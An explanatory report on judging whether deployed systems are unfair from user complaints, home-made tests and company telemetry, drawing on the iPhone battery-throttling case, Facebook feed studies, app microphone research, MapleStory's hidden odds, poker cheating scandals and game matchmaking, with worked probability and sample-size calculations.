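# User suspicion and telemetry as evidence that a deployed system is unfair

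## What does it mean to accuse a deployed system of being unfair, and who holds the evidence?

A deployed system is software that the public already uses, such as an online game, a ride-hailing app, a social media feed or an AI assistant. The company that runs it can change it at any time and can show different things to different people, often without telling anyone. Users who notice something odd sometimes conclude that the system works against them, and the company usually denies it. For example, a player suspects that a game picks opponents so that he loses, or a subscriber suspects that a chatbot has quietly become worse.

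Evidence in such disputes comes mainly from telemetry and outside tests. Telemetry is a running system's record of what it did, consisting of logs of requests, prices, matches, settings and outcomes, and the company keeps it. An outside test measures the system without the company's help, using only what a user can see or do. In a long dispute over Apple's iPhone, outsiders learned a good deal from tests alone but needed the company to learn the rest.

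### The iPhone slowdown

For years iPhone owners said that Apple slowed down old phones to make people buy new ones. The repair company iFixit wrote that these claims were mostly unsubstantiated rumours until December 2017.

The events behind the confirmed case began in autumn 2016, when Apple received reports of phones switching off with charge left in the battery. The Competition Appeal Tribunal explained the cause in *Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc* (2026), a claim on behalf of UK iPhone owners. A phone needs more power when it works hard, and an old, cold or nearly empty battery may be unable to supply it. The voltage then drops, and the phone shuts down to protect itself. On 23 January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an update to the phone's operating system, with a new performance management feature that measured temperature, charge and battery wear. When the readings indicated a risk of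 shutdown, the feature reduced the phone's demand for power, for example by capping the processor's speed or dimming the screen. In the release notes, Apple mentioned bug fixes and security and, from February, better power management to avoid shutdowns. It did not mention there that the feature could make a phone slower, and owners could not decline it.

Primate Labs, a Toronto company, makes Geekbench, which scores how fast a device runs. Its public database receives between 400,000 and 1.1 million user scores a month. The company's founder, John Poole, told a Canadian parliamentary committee how it had investigated users' complaints of slow phones, which began in September 2017 (Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2018). Primate Labs could not reproduce the problem in its laboratory and assumed that a recent update was still reorganising files in the background.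 In December, a Reddit user reported that a new battery had restored his phone to full speed. Poole then plotted about 120,000 scores from the database for two iPhone models, separating them by operating system version.

In the charts that Geekbench (2017) published, iPhone 6s scores under iOS 10.2.0 formed one peak around the average. Under iOS 10.2.1 that peak remained, but *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018) counts four smaller ones below it. These smaller peaks were more pronounced under iOS 11.2.0. The iPhone 7 chart did not change until iOS 11.2.0, when it began to look like the 6s chart under iOS 10.2.1. Batteries wear out gradually and at different rates, so wear alone should lower scores by a continuous range of amounts. Distinct clusters that start with one software version suggest fixed speed limits. Poole had also excluded scores from phones in low-power mode,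 which removed one innocent explanation for the clusters.

Within days, another outsider, the developer Guilherme Rambo, found the component of iOS 10.2.1 that controls processor speed and power, according to 9to5Mac's *Geekbench developer links iPhone performance issues to battery age and iOS updates*. Apple responded on 20 December, explaining that ageing lithium-ion batteries become less able to supply peak current, as quoted in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here's Why* (Gray, 2017). It then apologised to customers in *A message to our customers about iPhone batteries and performance* (2017), reproduced by The Loop, but denied that it had ever degraded a product "to drive customer upgrades". Apple also cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery from $79 to $29 (Fortune, 2018).

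Regulators and claimants pursued Apple for years, all complaining that it had not told people what the update could do. Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million (AGCM, *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles*, 2018), and an Italian court later rejected Apple's appeal, iSpazio reported. In France, Apple agreed to pay €25 million for failing to tell users that updates could slow their phones, according to Burnett's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020) describes Apple's settlement with California and 33 other US states, and mentions a separate class action settlement of up to $500 million. The US settlements resolved allegations without a trial, so the sums are poor evidence of what Apple intended.

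### Effect, cause, scope and intent

"Apple slows down old phones to sell new ones" sounds like a single claim. It has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

The effect is what changed or differs. Here, some phones did run slower than before, and Apple accepted that users could notice, for instance when apps took longer to open.

Primate Labs first attributed the iPhone slowdown to routine housekeeping after an update, then to worn batteries, and finally to a deliberate software limit that worn batteries triggered. Owners who blamed the battery and owners who blamed Apple were therefore both partly right. Poole told the Canadian committee that his scores linked the slowdown to iOS 10.2.1 but did not show exactly what Apple had changed or why.

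The parties never agreed on the scope of the effect, meaning which users it reached. Poole spoke of a "non-trivial number" of devices. Apple's Canadian counsel, Jacqueline Famulak, told the same committee that complaints about unexpected shutdowns involved a very small number of phones, and Apple has since argued in the UK case that most users would have noticed nothing. The Geekbench scores cannot establish what share of phones was affected, because people with slow phones have more reason to run a speed test. The scores are better for comparing groups. Poole compared 192 Canadian results with 1,580 American ones and found similar distributions. He did not find the iPhone pattern in the popular Android phones and laptops he sampled.

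The question of intent applies to two decisions by Apple: slowing the phones and not telling users. Apple meant to limit the phones' speed, and gave a reason that even its opponents now largely accept. In the UK case, by Apple's summary, the claimant concedes that Apple did not slow phones to induce upgrades. Asked in 2018 whether Apple had withheld the information on purpose, Famulak answered that it was "not intentional". In the defence it filed in 2025, Apple said it had kept quiet because it wanted feedback from ordinary use, without users' reports being "tainted" by a warning. The Competition Appeal Tribunal did not understand anyone to dispute that Apple had chosen what to disclose. The claimant says that Apple was protecting its reputation and sales, a claim that has yet to be tried.

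A company can also profit from a confusion that it did not plan. Poole put the price of a battery at roughly $100 and a new iPhone at $1,000, and some of his customers told him they had bought the phone when a battery would have been enough. He still did not think Apple had planned it. In *Proceedings initiated against Samsung and Apple for smartphone software updates*, Italy's AGCM alleged a commercial policy of reducing performance to induce new purchases. When it announced the fines, it found that the updates had sped up the replacement of phones and that the companies had failed to inform owners. Those findings cover effect and disclosure but not the alleged motive.

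### Hidden bias, throttling and manipulation

Most accusations against deployed systems take one of three forms, and each asserts something different about the system.

To accuse a system of hidden bias is to claim that it gives one user or group worse results than another in the same situation, on grounds the company has not disclosed. For example, two passengers might ask for the same ride at the same moment, and one might get a higher price because of something the app has recorded about her. To test the claim, somebody has to keep the situation the same and vary only the user.

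To accuse a company of throttling is to claim that it deliberately holds a service below what it could deliver. The company may be limiting a processor's speed, the number of people who see a post, or the computing a language model uses to answer. The useful comparison is usually with the same service at an earlier date, or with what the customer paid for.

To accuse a system of manipulation is to claim that it chooses what to show or do in order to steer users towards something that benefits the company, by means they cannot see and would object to. The accusation therefore includes a claim about intent. A test can show that people buy more after the system treats them in a certain way without showing whether anyone designed it for that purpose. The iPhone complaint combined an accusation of throttling, which Apple admitted in substance, with one of manipulation, which it denied.

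Intent is harder to locate in a system that learns from data. Engineers may set the software to maximise purchases, and it may arrive at a tactic that none of them wrote or foresaw. An accusation of manipulation then has to rest on evidence about the decision to set that goal and any decision to leave the system running after seeing the results.

### When a difference is unfair

An accurate report that "something is different" may describe unequal treatment, an unannounced change or a malfunction, none of which is necessarily unfair.

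Software often treats users unequally, and much of this is harmless, such as a student discount or a page in the reader's own language. The iPhone feature treated phones with worn batteries differently from phones with fresh ones, and battery wear was directly related to the problem. A cap based on how recently the owner had looked at new phones would have had no such connection. Unequal treatment should be called unfair when its basis is unrelated to the service or forbidden by law. Secrecy can make it unfair even when the basis is sensible. An iPhone owner who did not know that the battery had triggered the cap had no reason to try the cheap repair.

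Companies constantly make changes without announcing them, and nobody could read a full list. The UK tribunal had said earlier in the case that manufacturers have no general duty to explain the engineering compromises in a product, and Apple relied on that remark when it asked the tribunal to throw out the claim. In March 2026 the tribunal ruled that this case differed because Apple had intervened in phones that customers already owned, without explaining the drawback or letting them refuse. It let the claim go on but struck out the parts concerning phones that came with the feature already installed and the period after March 2018, when iOS 11.3 switched the feature off by default, notified users if a shutdown activated it and let them turn it off again. So the same processor limit can be arguably abusive on one phone and ordinary engineering on another. The tribunal was applying competition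 law and has not yet decided whether Apple broke it, but it would be sensible to draw the same distinction for other systems and call a change unfair when it takes away something users already had without telling them or letting them decline.

The chance to decline has to be practical. In its full decision, AGCM (2018) calculated that an owner who refused every update would have received about 70 prompts in 16 months. An owner who accepted could not go back to an earlier version.

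A malfunction is unintended, but it becomes unfair once the company knows of it and leaves uninformed users to bear the consequences. The Italian authority fined Samsung €5 million over an update that could cause serious malfunctions in Note 4 phones because it put more stress on their hardware. Samsung acted unfairly by pressing owners to install the update without a warning and by asking a high price for out-of-warranty repairs.

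### Who sees what

A user sees only her own history with a system. An iPhone owner could notice that her phone was slow and confirm it with Geekbench, but she could not find out why from the screen. Asking the company did not always help. Poole told the Canadian committee of reports that owners had taken slow phones to Apple stores, where staff said the battery was fine.

A user who compares results with a friend may learn less than they expect, because modern services often differ between users by design. Some services personalise, using data about each person to choose what that person gets. Companies also run A/B tests, experiments that give each user one of two versions of a system at random and compare the results. Two friends may see different prices or menus because they behaved differently in the past, were randomly assigned different versions, or looked an hour apart, and they cannot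 tell which from their screens alone.

The company can use the same randomness to measure a feature's effects. If Apple had given the performance feature to a random half of the phones with worn batteries, the two halves would otherwise have differed only by chance. Any larger gap in speed or shutdowns would have measured how much the feature slowed the phones and how well it prevented shutdowns. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't decide which phones get which software.

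The company also sees the histories of all its users' devices at once. According to AGCM, Apple put a diagnostic function into iOS 10.2 in December 2016 to study the shutdowns, a month before it released the remedy. Its support records showed that repairs for battery and shutdown problems on the affected models, excluding those due to a known batch of defective batteries, rose from about 2,500 in August 2016 to more than 4,000 in September, when iOS 10 came out. Inspectors who visited Apple's Italian offices also found evidence of what the company knew and when, which a speed test can't provide. An internal email from April 2016 gave instructions for answering customers whose phones had died with more than 10 per cent of charge left.

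The company that holds this material has an interest in the answer, which affects what it releases. In Canada, one member of parliament asked for the formula that decided when a phone would slow down, and Famulak replied that she would have to consult the parent company. Another asked for internal correspondence on whether to tell customers. Apple's outside counsel, Simon Potter, declined to promise it, citing the lawsuits under way, which included more than 50 class actions in the United States. His refusal proves little, because a company facing that much litigation would guard its correspondence whether or not it had anything to hide.

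Courts can compel disclosure, but the process is slow and piecemeal. In 2024 the Court of Appeal in London remarked on the "information inequalities" common in the early stages of such cases. Apple had by then handed over some documents, which the court understood to deal mainly with the feature's technical effects and what users would experience. They did not include documents on how Apple had considered responding to complaints, or on the internal discussions that led to its public explanation in December 2017. The claimant therefore had material on the feature's effects and their cause, but very little on Apple's intent. The Competition Appeal Tribunal still had to schedule hearings on unresolved disclosure when it made its order of 27 May 2026 in the same case, more than nine years after the update.

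## How much do complaints and small home-made tests prove?

An iPhone owner in 2017 could not wait years for a court to order disclosure, so she had to rely on her own experience, other people's complaints and perhaps a speed test. This evidence is usually weak but rarely worthless, and a simple probability calculation can show roughly how weak it is.

### Weighing a wave of complaints

The value of complaints as evidence depends on how often people complain when nothing is wrong. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true divided by the chance if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the accusation and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

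Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an online service has a real fault in 10% of months. A wave of complaints occurs in 80% of the months with a fault, but also in 30% of the months without one, because some users always have bad luck and one popular post can prompt thousands of others to look for problems. Over 1,000 months, the 100 faulty months would have 80 waves and the other 900 would have 270, so about 23% of the waves (80 of 350) would occur in faulty months. Seeing a wave therefore more than doubles the estimated probability of a fault, from 10% to 23%, but the service is still probably working properly.

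Working in odds gives the same answer. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, 80/30 or about 2.7, gives 0.30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.30/1.30, or 23%.

Suppose the company denies everything after 60% of the waves in faulty months and 95% of those in sound months. A denial would then follow 48 waves with a fault behind them and about 257 without, so it lowers the chance of a fault to about 16%. The drop is modest because the company would probably have issued a denial even if there were a fault. Silence or an admission would be much more informative, since it would follow 32 of the waves in faulty months and only 13 or 14 of those in sound months.

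| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Chance in a faulty month | Chance in a sound month | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wave of complaints | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 3% |
| A wave | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| A wave, then a denial | 48% | 28.5% | 1.7 | 16% |
| A wave and no denial | 32% | 1.5% | 21 | 70% |
| A dated report that strangers reproduce | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |

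The last row shows why the content of a complaint matters more than the volume. People post "it has got worse" every month. But a report rarely arises by accident if it gives the date, software version, steps and result, and strangers who repeat the steps get the same result. Dates are especially useful when an update was unannounced, because news of the update cannot have prompted complaints that began that day.

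Users also repeat complaints they have seen elsewhere. If waves of complaints on two forums arose independently, we could multiply the odds of a fault by 2.7 twice, which would raise its chance to 44%. If the second forum was only reacting to the first, its complaints add no evidence and the chance stays at 23%.

Someone has to estimate these percentages from past months in which it eventually became clear whether the system had a fault, and the result depends heavily on the estimate for sound months. A wave of complaints would raise the chance of a fault to 64% if waves occurred in 5% of sound months, but to only 13% if they occurred in 60%.

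### The missing denominator

A reader cannot tell from a forum alone whether there are more complaints than chance would produce, because the posts come only from people who had a bad experience and chose to write about it. The reader would also need the denominator, which is the number of people who could have had such an experience.

If a million players each play 100 matches of a fair game, with an even chance of winning each one, about 44,000 of them will lose ten in a row at some point. A player who has just done so may calculate the chance as 1 in 1,024 and conclude that the game is fixed. That is the chance of losing ten particular matches, but his streak could have started at any of the first 91. The chance that a streak starts at the first match is 1 in 1,024. For each of the next 90 it is 1 in 2,048, because the player must also have won the match before. These chances add up to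 about 4.5%, or 4.4% after allowing for the few players who have two such streaks. If one in a hundred of the 44,000 posts about it, the forum will have 440 truthful reports of losing streaks, even though the game is fair.

Suppose instead that the game were rigged to cut every player's chance of winning to 45%. About 101,000 players would then have a losing streak of ten. Anyone with the full match records could immediately distinguish this from the 44,000 expected in a fair game. If one in a hundred of these players posted about it, the forum would get about 1,010 posts instead of 440. A forum reader who didn't know how many people play, or what share of them post, couldn't tell which of those totals a fair game would produce. For a single player, such a streak is only about 2.3 times as likely in the rigged game as in the fair one (a likelihood ratio of 2.3).

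Complaints about prices and chatbots are skewed in the same way. Two friends who compare ride prices and find them equal have no reason to post the result, so almost all the screenshots that circulate show unequal prices.

### How users explain what they cannot see

Even a user who has correctly noticed an effect may be wrong about its cause. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of whom used the site daily. They asked each one whether a public post by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Facebook's software chose which posts to show, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that it left any out. These 25 thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

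The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with what Facebook had displayed. Seven people had assumed that certain friends simply never posted. Others had drawn conclusions about the friendship, like the participant who had never seen a woman's posts and "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". These users had blamed themselves or their friends for something the software did. Users can therefore suspect a company too little as well as too much, and when a fault is hard to see, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the system is sound. In the table above, the chance of a fault falls to 3% when nobody complains, but only because the example assumes that users notice most faults.

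Many participants were angry at first about the hidden posts. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter, often because the posts it hid were of little interest to them. The effect they suspected was real, but many no longer thought it unfair.

Participants also had theories about how the filter worked. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports ten of these "folk theories" from 40 users, and Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* lists them with the users' own explanations. One user thought that Facebook showed about 20% of a friend's posts, perhaps at random, and another thought it had worked out his politics. Some believed that plain text reached more people than photographs, and others that an original photograph reached more people than a shared one. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to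 change what they saw.

A theory of this kind can be wrong about the mechanism and still be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home heating in which people who wrongly thought of the thermostat as a tap that lets in more or less heat sometimes used less energy than people who understood it better. Similarly, a user may be right that her posts are reaching fewer people but wrong to blame a shadowban, a hidden limit on how widely a platform shows them. She would see the same drop if her posts were duller or the day was quiet.

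### How much users imagine

Companies and sceptics often reply that users see what they expect to see, and some evidence supports this. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players enjoyed an online game more when the screen displayed a shorter network delay, whatever the actual delay. They also report that around 2014 the dating site OkCupid told some users they were highly compatible with someone, regardless of their true score. Those users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users told that their compatibility was low.

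Research on fake controls seemed to support the same conclusion. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran an interview study and an online study of social media feeds with settings that were hard to check. Participants were more satisfied when a control was present, whether it worked or just shuffled the posts. The fake control raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed did not respond as participants expected, they often blamed themselves.

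Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, tested the idea again with a larger sample and more comparison groups. They randomly assigned 762 American adults to browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds under one of five conditions. Two groups had no control and saw the feed either in time order or shuffled. A third had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and a fourth had an identical-looking fake slider that showed different parts of a shuffled feed. The last group had a button that swapped the first two threads. Estimated satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points between any two groups on the seven-point scale. Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. A follow-up with 123 people viewing their own Twitter feeds also found little effect.

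Participants in the original study may have been responding to new posts rather than imagining an effect. They saw ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought them new things to read, while the later participants could keep scrolling. A related belief, long held by psychologists, has also fared badly in retests. It holds that merely having a choice, such as picking one's own lottery ticket, makes people feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choice rarely has this effect.

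"Users are imagining it" is also a factual claim, and its truth varies from case to case. What users have read about a system can affect how it feels to use, so their impressions are a poor measure of how it behaves. But nobody can assume the effect is large enough to explain a particular wave of complaints.

### Whether phones listen

Many people believe that their phone secretly records their conversations, because they have seen an advertisement for something they had just talked about. But they don't remember the thousands of advertisements that matched nothing, so they can't judge how unusual a match is. Outsiders can test the claim by checking the phone's network traffic, since any recordings it sends out must travel over a network.

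Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), a team based mainly at Northeastern University, examined the code and requested permissions of 17,260 Android apps in *Panoptispy*. About 44% requested access to the microphone. The team then ran 9,100 of the apps on ten real phones, mostly choosing ones whose permissions or code made a leak more likely. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes while the team decrypted the outgoing traffic and searched it for the byte patterns that mark the start of picture, sound and video files. The phones also held decoy files, in case an app sent out stored media without recording anything itself.

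The researchers found no app sending out audio. A null result is weak evidence unless the test would have caught the behaviour, so they wrote their own app that uploaded files in every format they were looking for. Their method recovered every format except raw, uncompressed audio, which they thought apps were unlikely to send because the files are large.

The sample size also limits how common the behaviour could be. If a fraction p of such apps uploaded recordings during a test like this, the chance of seeing none in n apps would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 9,100 apps, that is roughly one app in 3,000, so a higher rate is hard to reconcile with finding none.

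The limit applies only to similar apps and to behaviour that the test could detect. Because the test tapped the screen at random, it could not log in to an account, and the team did not examine what apps did in the background. An app could also turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text, as two voice assistants in the study, Hound and Robin, openly did. The study is good evidence that apps do not widely upload recordings while in use, but much weaker evidence against subtler methods.

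The team did find other recordings leaving the phone. The delivery app GoPuff recorded its own screen and sent the video to an analytics company, Appsee, as soon as the app started, according to Threatpost. Android required no permission for this. After the researchers reported it, GoPuff removed Appsee's software and changed its privacy policy. Several photo-editing apps also uploaded users' pictures to their own servers without clearly saying so. Users had suspected the microphone, but they had no way to notice the screen recording and so no reason to complain about it.

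Cox Media Group and two smaller firms later sold a marketing service called "Active Listening", which they claimed could target people using conversations picked up by their smart devices. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists at a large markup. The firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 to settle the charges, under orders that the FTC (2026) finalised in August. An apparent confession needs a likelihood ratio too, because a firm selling advertising had a commercial reason to say that it listened whether or not it did.

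### Paired tests and the noise floor

A user can get better evidence than a complaint by running a paired test. For instance, to check whether a ride-hailing app charges more when the battery is low, she can put a charged phone next to a nearly flat one and request the same trip on both at the same moment. Traffic and demand are the same for both requests, so their effects largely cancel out when she subtracts one price from the other.

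Two phones with equally full batteries would still sometimes show different prices. The app may update its prices between two taps, or place the phones at slightly different points on the street. The company may also have put the two accounts in different groups of an A/B test that has nothing to do with batteries.

An A/A test measures how much results differ between two identical setups. The tester sets up two phones the same way, requests the same trip on both many times and records the gap between the results each time. The typical size of these gaps is the noise floor, and a claimed effect has to be clearly larger than this. Comparisons over time need the same kind of baseline. Websites that test AI models every day, for example, need a measure of how much a model's score moves when nobody has changed the model.

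An A/A test can also reveal a faulty set-up. Over many trials, the price gaps between the two phones should average about zero. If the second phone consistently gets higher prices when both batteries are full, something about that phone or its account affects the price. A tester who then gave that phone the low battery would wrongly attribute this difference to the battery. Testers can guard against this by choosing at random, before each trial, which phone gets the low battery.

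### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the price gaps between identical phones in the A/A test have a standard deviation of 8%, so about two thirds of the gaps are smaller than 8% in either direction and about one in twenty is larger than 16%. The tester suspects that a low battery adds 6% to the price and wants to know how many pairs she needs.

Averaging reduces the noise. The average of n independent pairs has a standard deviation, called the standard error, of 8% divided by the square root of n. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, so she ignores any average smaller than 1.96 standard errors. She also wants statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the 6% gap if it is real. The true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations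 below its centre.

The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

6 = 2.80 × 8 / √n

Solving for n gives (2.80 × 8 / 6)², or about 14 pairs. If she has to estimate the 8% from the same pairs instead of from a long A/A test, she needs about 16.

With only one pair, she has almost no chance of learning anything. Identical phones would show a gap of 6% or more about 45% of the time. If the low battery added 6%, the gap in a single pair would exceed the threshold only about 12% of the time. A widely shared comparison of Uber prices on two phones, one well charged and one nearly flat, has this weakness.

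Likelihood ratios also show that a single pair is weak evidence for or against the accusation. A pair with a 6% price difference is only 1.3 times as likely if the true gap is 6% as if there is none. Someone who gave the accusation a 10% chance should raise that to 13%. Fourteen pairs with an average difference of 6% have a likelihood ratio of about 51, which would raise the chance from 10% to 85%. A single pair with equal prices would lower it from 10% to about 8%.

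Halving the suspected gap quadruples the number of pairs needed. Detecting a 3% gap would take 56 pairs, and a 1% gap about 500. With the same noise, one pair has an 80% chance of revealing a gap of about 22%, so a single test can be persuasive when the effect is large and the tester already knows the noise floor.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Fourteen pairs of screenshots taken within a minute on the same street provide closer to one pair's worth of evidence than fourteen, because whatever made the phones differ the first time is probably still affecting them. The tester also has to decide the number of pairs in advance. If she stops as soon as the gap looks convincing, she will raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

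Testing many suspicions has a similar effect. A group of users might check whether prices depend on any of 20 separate things, such as the battery, the phone's model or the payment card. Even if none of them matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will pass the 5% threshold. The group will probably post that result and leave out the other 19. Testing that one suspicion again on new data would deal with the problem with little extra work.

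### What complaints can find that tests miss

A careful test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A fault might affect one user in 10,000 because it needs an old phone, a particular language setting and a slow connection. A test of 14 randomly chosen phones would have about a 0.1% chance of including an affected one. Among a million users, about 100 would have the fault, and some of them would complain.

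In the iPhone slowdown case, the useful clue came from the Reddit user with the new battery, after Primate Labs' laboratory tests had found nothing. He had tested only one phone, but he had changed one specific thing and described a result that other owners could check.

Users can also be right that something is happening before they can explain it. In the study by Eslami and colleagues, 15 of the 40 participants knew that Facebook filtered their feed, and 12 of those had worked it out by comparing how often different friends appeared. One, who had about 900 friends but felt that she saw only 30 of them, said "there's something going on, I just don't know what it is".

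Complaints also come early and take almost no work to collect, so they are a reasonable way to decide where to look. A 23% chance of a fault justifies an afternoon of searching the logs if the fault could be harming thousands of people, but it is far too low to justify accusing a company of anything.

Some users are better placed than others to notice filtering. The participants who knew about Facebook's filter opened the site 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for those who did not. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook showed page and group managers how many people each post had reached, and the numbers varied too much for everyone to be seeing every post.

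## Are online games rigged against their players?

Online games show players their wins, losses and rewards. Because thousands of people play under the same rules, a group that pools its results can sometimes measure what no single player could. Players have caught real fraud this way, but some of their most common suspicions concern things that the games don't show them.

### MapleStory's hidden odds

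In MapleStory, a role-playing game from the South Korean company Nexon, players could pay about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50) for a Cube, which replaced the bonus abilities on a piece of equipment with new ones at random. In January 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition and consumer regulator, announced that Nexon had secretly changed the odds to players' disadvantage.

When Cubes went on sale in 2010, every ability was equally likely. Nexon made the popular ones rarer that September. From August 2011 to March 2021, some of the most popular options did not appear, according to the business news site KED Global. In August 2011, Nexon posted a notice saying the Cube had not changed. The commission also examined the Black Cube, which could raise an item's grade. Nexon lowered the chance of a rise to the top grade from 1.8% in July 2013 to 1.4% by that December, and to 1%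 in January 2016, so the average number of Black Cubes a player needed rose from 56 to 100.

A player could not discover this by comparing results with a friend, because both had the same reduced odds. Even someone who knew the original figure of 1.8% would have needed about 1,850 Black Cubes for an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 1%. An outcome that never occurs is easier to detect. If a result really came up once in 100 Cubes, players who used 300 between them would have only a 5% chance of never seeing it. But Nexon had not published the odds, so players could not tell whether a missing result was impossible or just very rare.

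In February 2021, Nexon announced in its update notes that certain random bonuses would now be equally likely, which implied that they had not been before. Players protested, and in March Nexon published the Cube odds, including the combinations that could not occur.

The commission fined Nexon 11.6 billion won ($8.85 million) over the games MapleStory and Bubble Fighter (The Korea Times, *Nexon faces hefty fines for alleged deceptive practices on in-game items*, 2024). The fine was about 2% of the 550 billion won Nexon had earned from Cubes. A week later, Nexon said it would stop selling Cubes (Asia Business Daily, *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed*). In November 2024, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld an order that Nexon refund one player 5% of the 11 million won he had spent (The Korea Times, 2024). Nexon also accepted a mediation decision in a case brought for about 5,800 users and paid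 about 21.9 billion won in total (Chambers, *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, 2025).

Nexon is still contesting the fine, arguing that no law required it to publish odds at the time and that the penalty is therefore retroactive regulation. The commission replies that concealing information that affects a purchase was already illegal (NewsTomato, 2026, *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기*). The Seoul High Court had planned to rule on 2 September 2026 but reopened the case and set another hearing for 28 October (정, 2026, *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로*). Because the dispute is about the law, a win for Nexon would not mean that the odds had stayed the same.

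South Korea has required game companies to publish these odds since March 2024, and lawmakers later added triple damages and a reversed burden of proof in civil cases, according to the law firm Hwawoo. Players now have better evidence because they can count their results and compare them with the published odds.

### Absolute Poker and UltimateBet

In two online poker scandals, players proved the cheating themselves. Poker sites give each player a hand history, which lists the bets in every hand they played, their own cards and any cards that opponents showed at the end. Many players keep these records in databases and share them.

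In 2007 and 2008, players noticed accounts on Absolute Poker and UltimateBet that won far too much for the reckless way they played. An illustrative calculation shows how strong this evidence can be. Results in no-limit hold'em typically have a standard deviation of about 100 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet). Over 3,000 hands, the average per 100 hands then has a standard error of 100/√30, or about 18 big blinds. Suppose an excellent player would average a win of 10 big blinds per 100 hands, and a suspicious account has averaged 100. The account is about five standard errors above excellent play, and an excellent player would do that well by luck in roughly one of every 2.4 million samples of this size. Among 100,000 excellent players, the chance of finding even one such record would be about 4%.

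Players could not tell from win rates alone how the accounts were winning, and they got the evidence that showed it by accident. In September 2007 Marco Johnson finished second in an Absolute Poker tournament to an account called Potripper and asked the site for his hand history. It sent him a spreadsheet with every player's hidden cards for the whole tournament, along with account numbers and internet addresses, including those of people only watching.

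Other players went through the file and found that Potripper had folded his first two hands before an observer joined his table. For about the next 20 minutes, he never folded before the first shared cards appeared. He then did so when an opponent held a pair of kings. The players traced the observer's account and internet address to people connected with the company. Absolute Poker had at first denied that such cheating was possible, but it admitted a breach in October.

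UltimateBet later confirmed that cheats had used unauthorised software to see opponents' cards. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licensed both sites from a Mohawk territory in Canada, fined Absolute Poker $500,000 and UltimateBet $1.5 million. UltimateBet refunded about $22 million.

The cheating scandals do not support some poker players' belief that sites deal the cards unfairly, for example to create exciting hands. The cheats could see everyone's cards, so they didn't need to change the deal.

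### How skill-based matching works

Accusations of rigging are harder to test when they concern matchmaking, the software that selects opponents for each game. Most competitive games try to match players of similar skill. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains how the company does this in Call of Duty, its series of online shooting games.

After each match, the software updates every player's skill score by comparing their performance with everyone else's. An unexpected result changes the score more than an expected one. Every five seconds, the software goes through the players waiting for a match. For each one, it ranks the others by a combined distance based on location, skill and controller type, and tries to build a match from the nearest.

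Each waiting player, or group of friends, accepts only opponents within a certain range of skill. Someone at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 might accept 0.55 to 0.75. The software could then add a player at 0.575, if that player's own range included 0.65, but not one at 0.50. Another rule limits the gap between the best and worst players in the match. Both limits widen the longer someone waits, and faster than the limits on connection quality, which has priority. When the match is full, the software divides the players into two teams with the smallest possible difference in total skill. Even small differences matter, because if eleven players are average and the twelfth is better than 80% of the population, the twelfth player's team has more than a 70% chance of winning.

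Honest matching of this kind can feel like rigging. A player who wins more than usual gets a higher score, then meets stronger opponents and starts to lose. His win rate drifts back towards half however much he improves, and he may conclude that the game is punishing him for winning. He is right about the effect, but the game would match anyone with his score the same way. To show that the game was arranging his losses, he would need evidence that his chances of winning fell after a winning streak by more than his new score could explain, and only the company has the scores.

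### Matching to keep people playing

In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed "engagement optimized matchmaking", which selects the pairings of opponents expected to keep the most people playing, whether or not the matches are even. Most of the researchers worked at Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of the FIFA and Madden NFL sports games.

The idea came from data on one of EA's games. Players who had lost three matches in a row had a 5.1% chance of not playing again for at least seven days. The chance was 4.9% after two wins and a loss, 3.7% after three wins, and about 2.7% after two losses followed by a win.

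The system uses two players' skill scores to estimate the chance of each result of a match between them. It then predicts how likely each player is to quit playing after each result, given their recent record, and adds the two risks. After doing this for every pair in the waiting pool, it chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total risk.

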